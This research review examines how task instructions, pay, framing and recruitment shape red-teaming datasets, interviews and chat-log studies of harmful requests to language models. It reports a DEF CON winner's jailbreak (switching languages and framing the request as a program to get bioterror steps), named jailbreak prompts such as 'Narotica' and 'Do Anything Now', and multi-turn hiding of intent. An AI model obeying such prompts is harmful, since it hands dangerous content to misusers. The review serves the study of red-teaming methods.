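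This explanation is plausible, but the levels differ in subject as well as detail. The middle level for autonomy is about copyright, and the most detailed one is about requesting a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. One of the resulting attacks was a request for a short poem about a hacker stealing source code, which has little to do with autonomy. Because each kind of harm had only one subcategory and one example, the experiment can't separate the effect of added detail from the effect of those choices. It does show that the wording affected how often attacks worked, since the researchers assigned the harm and the level of detail themselves.

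### Examples and definitions

Attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.217 when the instructions included examples and 0.144 when they didn't. The rate was 0.151 when the instructions defined harm and 0.187 when they didn't. Feffer and colleagues think that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition sets a boundary and may trigger a refusal.

The evidence for these two effects is much weaker because the researchers did not assign examples or definitions. Both simply came with the source texts. Only the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute texts had examples, and only the Meta and UK AI Security Institute texts had definitions. Let *A*, *M* and *U* be the success rates for the Anthropic, Meta and UK texts. If each text contributed about the same number of usable attacks, then

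(*A* + *U*)/2 = 0.217 and (*M* + *U*)/2 = 0.151, so *A* − *M* = 2 × (0.217 − 0.151) ≈ 0.13.

Attacks based on Anthropic's text therefore succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than attacks based on Meta's, and this difference accounts for much of both findings. Meta had also told people to keep each message to 30 words, and at least one rewritten version kept that limit. Some of the first drafts based on Meta's text hardly look like attacks. One says only that the writer feels down and needs some motivation. The word limit, or something else about Meta's text, could explain the lower success rate just as well as the definitions could.

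The results for length are similarly hard to interpret. Short and long instructions did better (0.180 and 0.192) than medium ones (0.149), and of the four properties, length was the strongest statistical predictor. But the KAIST text had 73 words and the UK one 373, so length partly reflects which organiser wrote the text.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more capable attacker, a proprietary frontier model. The effects of examples and definitions were in the same direction as before, but they were no longer significant in the main test, which accounted for other differences between the five texts. Both effects were highly significant when the researchers did not account for those differences. That second result is weak reassurance, because the thousands of attacks still come from only five texts, and collecting more attacks from the same texts would not show which feature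 of a text made the difference.

### How much the instructions matter

To compare the instructions with other influences, Feffer and colleagues fitted a model of the form

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b* + *u*_harm + *u*_text + *u*_target,

where *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds and *b* combines the effects of detail, length, examples and definitions. Each *u* is a shift that belongs to one kind of harm, source text or target model. The quantity *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The shifts had a standard deviation of 0.214 for kinds of harm and 0.273 for targets, so a typical shift multiplies the odds by e^0.214 ≈ 1.24 or e^0.273 ≈ 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeed to begin with, that raises the rate to about 20% or 21%.

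The researchers conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. This seems right for their five targets, which all have publicly available weights and are mostly small, but it does not hold when a proprietary frontier model is added. With that sixth target, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 5.7. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included. Even without this problem, three kinds of harm and five models would give only rough estimates.

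The four instruction properties explained about 6% of the variation in success. Adding the kind of harm, the source text and the target raised this to about 10%. Most of the variation was between individual attacks, so knowing the instructions does little to help predict whether a particular prompt will work. Average success rates can still differ noticeably, and red-teaming reports usually publish averages. For example, the success rate was 50% higher with examples than without them.

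The instructions also changed the content of the attacks. With the same target, kind of harm and level of detail, Gray Swan's instructions led to a prompt that cast the target as a forum moderator scanning for members in distress, and Anthropic's led to one that cast it as a therapist with a distressed client. The same model wrote both prompts with the same settings, though someone who found them in a log might think two quite different people wrote them. Feffer and colleagues chose these two prompts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

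The experiment shows that instructions can shape red-teaming output. Its main limitation is that all the attackers were AI agents, so it does not measure demand effects in people. Language models follow instructions because their developers trained them to. The agents were not paid and, unlike Orne's volunteers, had no reason to worry about ruining the study. They may be more or less sensitive to wording than people are. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with human participants, and they hope theirs will encourage such research.

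### What STAR left to the participants

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project in which software generated different instructions for each conversation. The 225 red-teamers, all living in the United States, held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot in January 2024. Each time, the software selected a rule for the chatbot to break, a low, medium or high level of adversariality, and a purpose to imitate, such as looking for information. If the rule was about hate speech or stereotypes, it also selected a group to target by race, gender or both. The red-teamers chose the topic.

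The instructions limited that choice to topics on which the chatbot might break the assigned rule. Participants could also take a random suggestion. They decided what to write, which tactics to try and when to stop, and conversations averaged about 16 turns. The transcripts can therefore show how people go about persuading a chatbot, but not how many of them would ever want a racist joke from one, because the software assigned some participants to try to get one.

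The topics followed the instructions closely. Weidinger and colleagues combined a sample of their STAR conversations with samples from Anthropic's crowd task and DEF CON 31, then sorted them all into 20 groups by subject. About a quarter of the STAR conversations were in a group about gender and racial bias, mostly concerning women, another 16% were in one about racism, and 14% were in one about medicine and wellness. The largest group for Anthropic's workers, at 21%, was requests for help with malicious acts.

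Weidinger and colleagues describe the DEF CON instructions as more open-ended than their own. The DEF CON conversations clustered around narrow failures, such as leaks of personal data, and they take this as a sign that open instructions don't guarantee broad coverage. But the DEF CON participants were working through 21 set challenges, which included extracting a credit card number and getting the model to make arithmetic errors. DEF CON accounts for 359 of the 437 conversations in the mathematics group, as one would expect if people were doing the challenges.

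The fourth sample in the comparison was made up of conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. Only 13 of those 3,165 conversations were in the group of requests for help with malicious acts, compared with 797 of 3,767 from Anthropic's workers. But flagged conversations are a poor measure of misuse, because a person who got the harmful help they wanted would have little reason to flag the conversation. The samples also come from different models, so instructions can't account for the whole difference.

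Weidinger and colleagues also tried to make the attacks more realistic. They thought people might write more realistic attacks on their own group because they know the stereotypes better, so they had group members write half of the attacks on each group and outsiders write the rest. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, not a significant difference. But a realistic attack can still fail, so comparing success rates doesn't test whether members' attacks were more realistic.

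The STAR instructions contain several cues of the kind Orne studied. An example for a highly adversarial conversation includes a request to "pretend" to have a particular purpose, thanks for doing something uncomfortable, and a promise that nobody will ever attribute the participant's words to them. Such a promise should ease evaluation apprehension and might make people more willing to type shameful things. The project did not compare people who received the promise with people who didn't, so it can't show whether the promise had these effects.

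However, it assigned the level of adversariality at random, so someone could use the transcripts to measure how much one paragraph of instructions changes what people write. Weidinger and colleagues focus instead on how the chatbot's failures varied with the group under attack.

### Writing questions to fool a model

Some of the best randomised evidence from people comes from a harmless task. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 741 Mechanical Turk workers wrote questions about the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. They wrote five questions about each passage and marked the answers. The researchers randomly assigned workers to try to fool the language model BERT, to try to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model present.

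All workers earned 75 cents per passage. Those trying to fool a model also saw its answers and earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, which doubled their pay if it got every question wrong. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the instructions, the feedback and the bonus. An ordinary contest similarly combines a task with a leaderboard and a prize.

For BERT, Kaushik and colleagues compared three sets of 1,130 questions about the same passages. The first set contained ordinary questions. The second was a random sample of questions people wrote when trying to fool the model, whether or not they succeeded. The third contained only questions that had fooled it.

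| First word | Ordinary questions | Attempts to fool BERT | Only successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

Trying to fool the model changed what people asked, and discarding the questions that failed to fool it changed the mix again. Questions beginning with "when" fell from 148 to 103 when people tried to fool the model, and to 50 once only the successful questions remained. BERT was probably good at dates, and workers who noticed this had a financial reason to ask about something else, so the drop doesn't show that they had lost interest in when things happened.

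To build published red-teaming datasets, researchers often instruct people to break a model and then keep the attacks that worked. If this process affects which topics appear in the data, a topic could be common because the model handles it badly, or rare because the model's safeguards are good. A dataset with few successful requests for bomb instructions would then be consistent with any level of interest in bombs.

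The change also depended on the target model. In samples of 100 questions from each BERT set, 7 of the ordinary questions required reasoning about numbers, compared with 18 of the attempts to fool the model and 11 of the successful attempts. The corresponding samples for ELECTRA barely differed. A few workers wrote puzzles about the numbers in a passage, although they had been instructed not to ask about how the passage was put together.

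Kaushik and colleagues then used the questions to train new models. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on a broad set of other tests. A BERT model trained on ordinary questions did significantly better than one trained on adversarial questions on 9 of 12 such tests, and on 6 of them its share of exactly correct answers was more than ten percentage points higher. On a test of biomedical questions, it got 35.1% exactly right, compared with 23.5% for a model trained on the questions that had fooled BERT.

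Models trained on randomly selected attempts also typically did better than models trained only on successful ones. The researchers suggest that trying to fool a model shapes the data more than succeeding does. Adding the adversarial questions to a larger ordinary dataset reduced the disadvantage but didn't always remove it.

A misuse detector trained on contest transcripts could have a similar weakness. It might recognise attacks from other contests well but do worse on criminals who have no judge to impress and no reason to vary their prompts. This extrapolates from reading questions to harmful requests, and from models that are now old and very small, so the effect probably won't be the same size. The experiment still gives developers a reason to test detectors on data that doesn't come from red-teaming.

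### Pay, framing and anonymity

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments that varied how people were paid for trying to get a model to produce harassment. Participants were recruited on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The control group earned bonuses for harm alone, while the other group's bonuses also depended on how much a reply differed from earlier ones. The novelty bonuses could be no higher than the control group's in one experiment and no lower in the other, which helps separate the effect of rewarding novelty from the effect of the amount paid.

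The novelty bonus led people to explore new areas and made harassment harder to elicit. So how a bonus is calculated can change the range of attacks in a dataset even when the target harm stays the same. But both groups were paid to elicit that harm, so the comparison does not show what either would have typed without a paid goal.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned human red-teamers to different framings of the same task, such as a game or a safety audit, or to take part either anonymously or under their own names. Random assignment is practical, even with skilled people. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a study in which 40 participants each spent eight hours trying to break into a test network, and one member of each matched pair was randomly chosen to have access to an AI assistant. That study varied the tools and kept the task the same. The nearest evidence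 on framing and anonymity still comes from psychology experiments on tasks other than red-teaming.

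## What red-teamers say about their motives

Researchers can also ask people why they red-team. Interviews and surveys are the most direct evidence about motive, because transcripts don't record people's reasons. But people can easily slant their answers by choosing what to say.

### Curiosity, fun and concern

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski held video interviews with 28 people who had tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each to suggest others. The group included software engineers, professors, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

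Most of the red-teamers did it in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. One described getting caught up for an hour or two in something they hadn't meant to try. Many were also worried about harm, and one wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive didn't have his systems under control. Some red-teamed for a living, one hoped to be hired to do it, and many mentioned the credit or attention they got for posting a good example.

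Some red-teamers treated red-teaming as a game of getting the model to explain how to cook methamphetamine, evade tax or raise the dead. One participant challenged friends and family to play. A topic classifier would label the methamphetamine request as drug crime and the one about raising the dead as fantasy, but in this game the two requests serve much the same purpose. Part of a topic's appeal is that the model refuses it, so hobbyists' choice of topics probably reflects what developers have trained models to refuse as well as what hobbyists care about.

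A prize-winner at DEF CON 32, whose account CSET published, describes similar motives, plus money. The winner went to the convention to learn about red-teaming and began by trying to jailbreak the contest model, as they do with any new model. A conversation with a colleague gave them the idea of asking about a bioterror attack with Botox. The model refused a plain request and one in which the winner claimed to want to stop such an attack. It complied when the winner wrote in Japanese, asked for the steps as a computer program and requested the answer in Korean.

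The winner later chose legal advice as a topic, partly because they remembered a story about a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research. When an adjudicator wrote that the report had great potential but needed 20 different prompts, the winner resumed work, with motivation that was "both monetary and interpersonal". This is one successful contestant's recollection, but it shows that an alarming topic can come from a professional's idea of what could go wrong.

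### Why nobody confessed

Inie and colleagues concluded that being non-malicious is one of five defining features of red-teaming. Their interviewees said they had no interest in doing harm or breaking the law. The researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to tell them about illegal activity, and add that they were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks a model to commit fraud falls outside their definition and has good reason not to post about it, so the researchers probably wouldn't have recruited them anyway. The study is good evidence about enthusiasts who share their work, but it can't show that people who jailbreak models are generally harmless.

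Even a random sample of this size would leave the question open. Let *p* be the share of jailbreakers with misuse intent and *q* the chance that such a person would admit it to an interviewer. The probability that none of 28 people admits it is

(1 − *pq*)²⁸.

If 30% of jailbreakers intend misuse and one in ten of those would admit it (both figures are invented), then 3% of all jailbreakers would admit it. The probability that none of 28 jailbreakers would admit it is then 0.97²⁸, or about 43%.

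Interviewees also cared how they came across on much smaller matters. One talked about wanting to "subjugate" AI agents and later asked the researchers not to make them stand out for saying it, so the researchers removed even the participant number from that quotation. The request looks like the evaluation apprehension that Rosenberg described. The paper thanks most of the interviewees by name, and people who expect to be named may prefer to describe their hobby as playful or public-spirited.

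The interviewers took some sensible precautions. They didn't explain the study's aims until the end, which made it harder for people to tailor their answers. They also asked for live demonstrations, which are harder to embellish than stories, although they show how someone works and not why. One interviewee later helped analyse the transcripts. He knew the field well, but he may also have been inclined to accept the group's flattering view of itself.

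### Jailbreaking by ordinary users

Only some of the people who try jailbreaks are enthusiasts who post them. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that 28% of about 900 surveyed chatbot users said they had intentionally jailbroken a chatbot. These users were slightly more likely than the others to be men and to be young, and they rated their own knowledge of chatbots more highly.

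The survey asked jailbreakers why they had tried to get something the chatbot had refused. Of the whole sample, 13.4% said they did it for entertainment, 14.2% to explore the chatbot's capabilities and limits, and 13.2% to get specific information. People could give more than one reason, and roughly half of the jailbreakers gave each reason.

Wanting the information is a much more prominent motive here than in Inie and colleagues' interviews. This may be a selection effect, since someone who wants an answer has no need to join a jailbreaking community or post about it. The methods also differ, and it is easier to tick "specific information" on a form than to bring it up in a recorded interview. Either way, red-teaming events that attract people who enjoy the challenge may miss many who jailbreak to get an answer.

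The 13.2% is not an estimate of misuse intent. It includes anyone who wanted a medical fact that an overcautious chatbot had withheld, which could make it too high for that purpose, but it could also be too low because a fraudster might lie about their motives or have no need to jailbreak anything.

### What organisers want from the public

Organisers' motives also affect what participants think they are there to do. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. The researchers found that the public could test only systems that companies had already built, and had no direct say in systems still in development. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

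The events also teach people how models fail and how to use them with that in mind. If teaching is a main purpose, a newcomer in a good session tries many things and is surprised by some of the results. The transcript then records someone learning, and the range of harms in it may reflect the lesson more than the person's motives.

Singh and colleagues also point out that people in the field use the word "attack" loosely. It can mean imitating a malicious person or putting a model under unusual conditions to check its accuracy, bias or reliability. A dataset described as a collection of attacks can therefore include many prompts whose writers weren't imitating a malicious person.

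### How dataset builders judge harm and realism

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and all had a background in computer science. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the findings mostly concern academic work.

Twenty of the 22 saw red-teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts for ones that make a model fail. They judged a dataset by how often its attacks worked and how much of that space they covered. Neither measure depends on whether a real person would type the prompt. Nineteen worked only with single prompts. But one interviewee had found that a model that refuses a direct question about bombs may answer it over several turns if the user hides their purpose, which someone with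 a real plan has an obvious reason to do.

People who reused a dataset usually also adopted its definition of harm. One drew on BeaverTails, a collection of questions in 14 harm categories, and complained that most of its harmful actions were rewordings of one another. Another focused on illegal advice because it seemed "most important and most straightforward", and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities. These choices are reasonable for testing a model, but when one team builds on another's dataset, a topic can stay common for years because somebody once thought it important, regardless of what people outside red-teaming ask for.

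Those who started from scratch also had to rely on their own judgement. A team building a dataset about stigmatised groups collected stigmas by asking people and reading papers, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether questions about smoking weed were harmful, because the law was different at home. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on their red-teaming.

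The interviewees' doubts about realism mostly concerned the model's answers. One said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", since a model asked how to build a bomb may give made-up instructions that wouldn't work. A builder then has to decide whether any answer that complies with the request counts as harmful, or only one with usable instructions. That decision matters a great deal for measuring danger, but it is unrelated to what the person asking wanted.

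Some researchers studied real-world conversations to see what people do without a researcher's instructions. One became interested after Reddit users posted chats with ChatGPT that included detailed answers about robbery. Another found an online community discussing how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot and collected the members' posts.

Four interviewees built datasets from people's interactions with models, and the researchers report that such data seemed more authentic and richer in context. But one of the four collected the data by running jailbreaking challenges with set scenarios, and another by holding testing sessions, so these conversations involved real people in staged situations. Forum posts aren't shaped by an organiser's instructions, but they have their own selection problem, since people presumably post chats that are funny or shocking and don't post any they mean to profit from.

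It is hard to tell researchers from misusers by their requests. For example, OpenAI cut off one lab's access to its models for violating its usage terms, because the lab's red-teaming involved generating harmful content. If OpenAI keeps a count of accounts banned for harmful use, that count may include the lab.

### Whom company testers have in mind

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, mostly at technology companies and universities. Few had used research on users to decide which harms to test. Asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave answers as different as people who easily believe others, teenagers, and "only consumers" of one company's shopping platform.

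The harms that red-teamers tested for often came from a list. One outside expert wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. His prompts reflect what worried the people who wrote the list. A manager also told him to use his imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. A real misuser would probably try the documented attacks first, so instructions like this could make the attacks in a company's records more inventive than actual misuse.

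Two testers said their bosses had wanted the defending team to win. One had heard hints about avoiding trouble later, and the other said furious leaders had ordered the attacks to stop. Testers under such pressure may hold back, and their records would then understate what they could have done. Both testers had reason to feel aggrieved, but their accounts are a reminder that employers don't always want red-teamers to find failures.

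One interviewee's company tried to make its testers more like real attackers by finding especially aggressive users, training them, and placing them among its professional red-teamers to cause disruption. This may reduce the selection effect if such users resemble people who misuse AI. It does little about the staging effect, because the company trained these users and assigned them to be disruptive.

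### Testing for stereotypes about oneself

A participant's own life can also make staged data more realistic. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, a group many Koreans look down on. Each received $38 for a session that included 45 minutes of trying to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

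Participants based many of their prompts on things that had happened to them or that they feared. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The participant asked the model to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then belittles the tutor in a phone call to a friend. Someone who hadn't experienced this prejudice might not have thought to include the phone call.

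The setting still had a strong influence. The researchers supplied optional prompt templates, which most people kept open throughout, and the most common approach came from a template that has the model play a prejudiced character. The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, so it couldn't test the participants' belief that outsiders would have done worse. Weidinger and colleagues did compare insiders with outsiders in the STAR project and found similar success rates, but they didn't measure realism either.

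The participants made the prejudice, and the situations in which people meet it, more realistic. They often had to write as if they held views they rejected, and one felt guilty about making up experiences. A detector trained on these transcripts might learn to recognize contempt for regional graduates quite well. But the writers were themselves the targets of that contempt, so it would be wrong to infer that they felt it.

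Many red-teamers said they wanted to find out what the AI would say about people like them, or to help protect others. One hoped that their own hurt would help make AI more ethical. These participants were probably sincere, but the researchers began each session with a 20-minute introduction that presented red-teaming as a way to make AI safer, so some of their sense of mission may have come from it.

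The work was also upsetting. Kim and colleagues measured the participants' state before and after the task and expressed each change as

*d* = mean change / standard deviation of the changes.

Distress rose by 1.08 on this scale, a large effect, and awareness of stigma rose by 0.71. Participants' regard for their own group fell by 0.47, while their self-esteem as individuals didn't change significantly. Five people reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant, whose attempts all failed, described the shame of trying to get a chatbot to agree that they were inferior. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from seeing stereotypes about oneself and how much came from reading offensive text for 45 minutes.

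Most participants nevertheless said they would take part again, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. They said this to the researchers who had just run the session, so some may have been polite. The researchers had also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. That was the right decision, but it left out the experiences of some of the people this prejudice may have hurt most.

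## Chat logs from ordinary use compared with red-teaming data

Interviews and surveys depend on what people are willing to say about themselves. Chat logs record what people typed when no organiser had given them a task, so they give a rough idea of how often ordinary users make harmful requests and what those requests are about.

### Where the logs come from

AI companies hold the most complete logs. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, for example, draws on 1.5 million conversations. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out in *How People Use ChatGPT* that companies release only summary statistics, sorted into categories they choose. An outsider can't check whether a category such as "practical guidance" includes help with committing a burglary.

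Other researchers ask users to donate their chat histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for theirs, a total of 202,590 conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their rights under European data protection law to get their records from OpenAI, then donated them. Donors presumably wrote most of these conversations before they had heard of the study, so the study can't have affected what they typed. But someone who had used ChatGPT for fraud would have good reason not to donate.

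Researchers can also run a chatbot themselves. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the public free access to OpenAI's models through a website that required no account. Users had to agree to the collection of their chats and then click "OK" on a second message saying their data might be published. From April 2023 to the end of April 2024, the site collected just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. A similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a demo of the open model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models.

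### What WildChat users wanted

Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers over the conversations. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged 8.12% of user turns (single messages from a user) as toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool seems to miss many toxic messages that the other catches. The total also depends on the cut-off. Zhao and colleagues counted any turn that Detoxify scored above 0.1, and a higher cut-off would have produced fewer flags.

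Of the turns that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.51% were sexual. The paper's appendix puts sexual content at 5.93% of all user turns, which would be 98% of the flagged ones. The two figures don't agree, but in both, sexual content makes up the large majority of flagged turns.

Many jailbreaks in the logs were exact copies of prompts that circulate online. The most frequent was "Narotica", which tells the model to ignore its rules and write an interactive erotic story. It appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, who sent it about 18 times each on average. "Do Anything Now", a general-purpose jailbreak, came from more users (531) but appeared less often (2,337 times). A count of prompts partly measures how persistent a few people were, as it does in contest records.

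Most people who want an erotic story have an elicitation goal but no misuse intent. If the characters are invented adults, it is hard to identify anyone who is harmed. Sexual material about real people or children is different, but the 88.51% figure doesn't separate it from the rest. So the finding that 10.46% of turns are toxic does not mean that about a tenth of what people type is attempted misuse.

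The logs also include both users' messages and the chatbots' replies, so the toxicity of each can be measured separately. In the first two months, the replies were toxic more often than the messages. The rate for replies dropped sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to an OpenAI model update. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) found that the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level in the same logs. A falling attack success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people are attempting attacks.

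### WildChat beside the 2022 crowd task

The requests in Anthropic's 2022 crowd task were mostly about discrimination, hate speech and violence, while sexual exploitation was among the less common labels. In WildChat, OpenAI's tool marked only 0.14% of user turns as hate and 0.79% as violence. These figures alone don't establish that people switch from asking for erotica to asking for insults when they are paid to be offensive.

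That may well be true, but the two sets of figures use different categories. Anthropic's reviewers labelled whole transcripts, and their labels included non-violent wrongdoing. The WildChat breakdown from OpenAI's tool has five categories: harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It has none for fraud, drugs or hacking, so a politely worded request for a phishing email might not be flagged. The tool also counts turns, which gives more weight to long conversations, such as an erotic role play that may produce thirty flagged turns when a question about explosives may produce one.

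Different categories probably don't explain the whole contrast. Even if the tool missed one non-sexual harmful turn for every turn it flagged, sexual requests would still make up about 44% of harmful turns, far more than one would expect from the crowd task.

A staging effect may explain the rest, since the crowdworkers had reasons to avoid embarrassing topics. But the two groups were also different people using different models, so the comparison can't show how much of the contrast comes from staging and how much from selection.

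### Logs from 2025 and 2026

According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), WildChat's largest public release covers conversations up to July 2025 and excludes those flagged as toxic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the project removed 1.54 million toxic conversations and kept 3.20 million, so about a third were toxic by the project's standard. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 10.46%, which is a share of turns. The newer collection also contains many repeated queries, and a filter for repeated wording cut its English conversations from about 1,017,000 to 248,000. Searching the ordinary public version for misuse will turn up very little, because the project has already removed most of it.

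In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged 3.65% of user turns, including 2.58% for sexual content. Sexual content therefore made up about 70% of flagged turns, a smaller share than in WildChat.

*ShareChat* (2025) covers five chatbot platforms and reports toxic user content in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection method. The rate was roughly 3% to 4% on Perplexity, an AI search service, and 11% to 13% on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The main category in its detector is rude or disrespectful language, so these figures reflect rudeness more than misuse.

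One log study comes much closer to recording actual harm. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled about two million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March. Grok generated an image in roughly 50,000 of them. The researchers estimate that about 3% of these image conversations, or around 1,500, produced a sexualised picture of a real person without that person's consent. This is about 0.07% of all the sampled conversations. Most of the targets appeared to be women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

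One can infer a good deal about intent from a request to Grok for a sexualised picture of a real woman, because Grok posts its answer in public and the picture harms her as soon as it appears, whatever the user does next. Some users may only have wanted to see whether Grok would comply, but they tested it on a real person. The requests were often gradual, and people asked for a more revealing version of a photograph, or a different outfit, more often than they asked Grok to remove clothing. A red-teaming challenge that told contestants to get a nude image could miss much of this behaviour.

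The Grok figure is probably too low as a measure of demand, because Fontana and colleagues counted only requests that Grok fulfilled. They also couldn't analyse 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, possibly because users had deleted them or X had taken them down.

| Log | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2023–24 (Zhao and colleagues) | User turns that at least one of two classifiers flagged | 10.46% |
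| LMSYS-Chat-1M, English part, 2023 (Zeng and colleagues) | User turns that OpenAI's tool flagged | 3.65% |
| Five chatbot platforms (*ShareChat*) | Conversations with toxic user content | 6.8% to 9.7% |
| Grok on X, early 2026 (Fontana and colleagues) | Image conversations that produced a non-consensual sexualised picture | About 3% |

Each row counts something different, so the table can't show a trend. No row measures people's intent to misuse AI, though the last comes closest.

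### Testing and performing without an organiser

Some people in the logs were red-teaming even though no one had organised them to do it. Zeng and colleagues describe the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models, and warn against treating the rates as typical of deployed chatbots. OpenAI's tool flagged 4.03% of opening messages and 3.25% of later ones, so many users came with a provocative request already in mind. The share of opening messages that contained harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% for one model to 7.03% for another. The models hadn't yet replied, so the difference must come from who chose each model or what people wanted to try on it.

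Zeng and colleagues also read a sample of messages that OpenAI's tool had flagged for harassment or hate but that a separate word-pattern detector had not. Only 8.1% were abuse aimed at the chatbot. The most common pattern was a template for asking the model to speak as a member of some group and say something toxic, which one of Anthropic's crowdworkers could easily have written. Copying was common here too. Of the messages that either detector flagged, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier one.

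*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which collected over 180,000 Grok threads from 2025, notes that people on a social platform have an image to maintain in front of others, which gives them reasons to show off or score points that they wouldn't have in a private chat. Someone who goads Grok into an offensive joke may want laughs from followers more than the joke itself. A contestant at a hacker convention has a similar incentive to impress an audience.

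Selection can both raise and lower the amount of misuse in WildChat's logs. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the site's anonymity drew people who wanted to say things they would avoid on a site with accounts. They also mention that people had shared the link on several Reddit forums, and that most users probably worked in or around IT. Free access to GPT-4 presumably attracted people who didn't want to pay for it. But users had just agreed to have their chats published, which gave them a strong reason not to plan a crime in them. The logs may therefore contain too many people seeking forbidden content for entertainment and too few with something serious to hide.

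Researchers still have to infer intent from text. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tells annotators that a query can look innocent and still be malicious, and asks them to consider its "likely intent". This is sensible, but the resulting label is an annotator's guess about someone they don't know. Annotators are also told to count a request for offensive language as malicious, which would include requests from people who are writing comedy, testing the model or bullying someone.

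### Comparing the texts themselves

Creo and colleagues compared event records with logs directly. They combined conversations from DEF CON 31 and 32 with WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two other collections, then measured how complex the users' messages were by their length, vocabulary, readability and so on. They expressed each difference as Cliff's delta,

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*),

where *X* and *Y* are the scores of messages drawn at random from the two groups. If the groups don't differ, δ is 0. They found a mean δ of only 0.016 when they compared jailbreaks with normal conversations and successful jailbreaks with failed ones. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, which means that a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal one in about 60% of random pairs.

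This fits the DEF CON 31 organisers' impression that successful attacks looked like ordinary prompts. But Creo and colleagues defined a jailbreak as any conversation containing toxic text, regardless of intent. That definition would miss a polite request for help with blackmail and could include an angry complaint about a broken printer. Their result shows that toxic messages are about as complex as other messages, which is narrower than the title suggests.

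Creo and colleagues compared whole datasets and found the largest differences between the two DEF CON events. For message length, δ had a magnitude of 0.45, so a random message from one event was longer than a random message from the other about 72% of the time. Both events drew on DEF CON attendees but had very different rules. They take this result as a sign that complexity doesn't depend much on the type of user. It also suggests that an event's rules can affect the text more than the difference between hackers and the general public does, although the target models also differed.

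A more general way to compare two collections is the classifier two-sample test. A researcher takes equal numbers of prompts from, say, a contest and a chat log, trains a classifier on some of them to predict which collection each came from, and tests it on the remaining *n*. If the collections don't differ, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy should be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 50/√*n* percentage points. With 1,000 test prompts that is 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 60% would be very unlikely by chance.

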